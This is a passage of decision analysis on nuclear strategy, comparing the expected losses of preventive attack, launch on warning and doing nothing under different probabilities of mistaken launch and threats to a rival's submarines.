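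Without a hedge, a government that thought there was more than a 72 percent chance that its fear was correct would do better to attack than to do nothing. If launch on warning is available, attacking is never the best choice, and launch on warning is better than doing nothing once the government puts that chance above about 11 percent.

This result is fragile. The top of Barrett and colleagues' range for mistaken launches was roughly 1 in 30 a year for each country. At that rate, the expected loss from four years of launch on warning would rise to about 33 if the fear were correct, which is worse than attacking. The hedge also fails if the rival can strike from nearby submarines. If early launch then cut the chance of defeat only from 40 to 36 percent, the added risk of an accident would cancel the benefit.

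The phrase "certain war" also makes the argument sound stronger than it is. If a preventive attack were certain to cause a nuclear war, its expected loss would be 100, and doing nothing would also have a lower expected loss. The reply supports early launch only when a government would otherwise attack and no safer hedge could be ready in time. Survivable forces that halved the danger without adding false alarms would reduce the expected losses to 20 and 2, plus the cost of the forces.

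A government could further reduce the risk of mistaken launch by waiting to adopt launch on warning until the threat to its submarines and mobile launchers was real. In the meantime, it could build sensors, train crews and tell the rival that it was doing so, while still planning to ride out an attack. However, it might misjudge when the threat had become real, and if it changed its plans during a crisis, the rival could take the change as a sign that it was about to attack.
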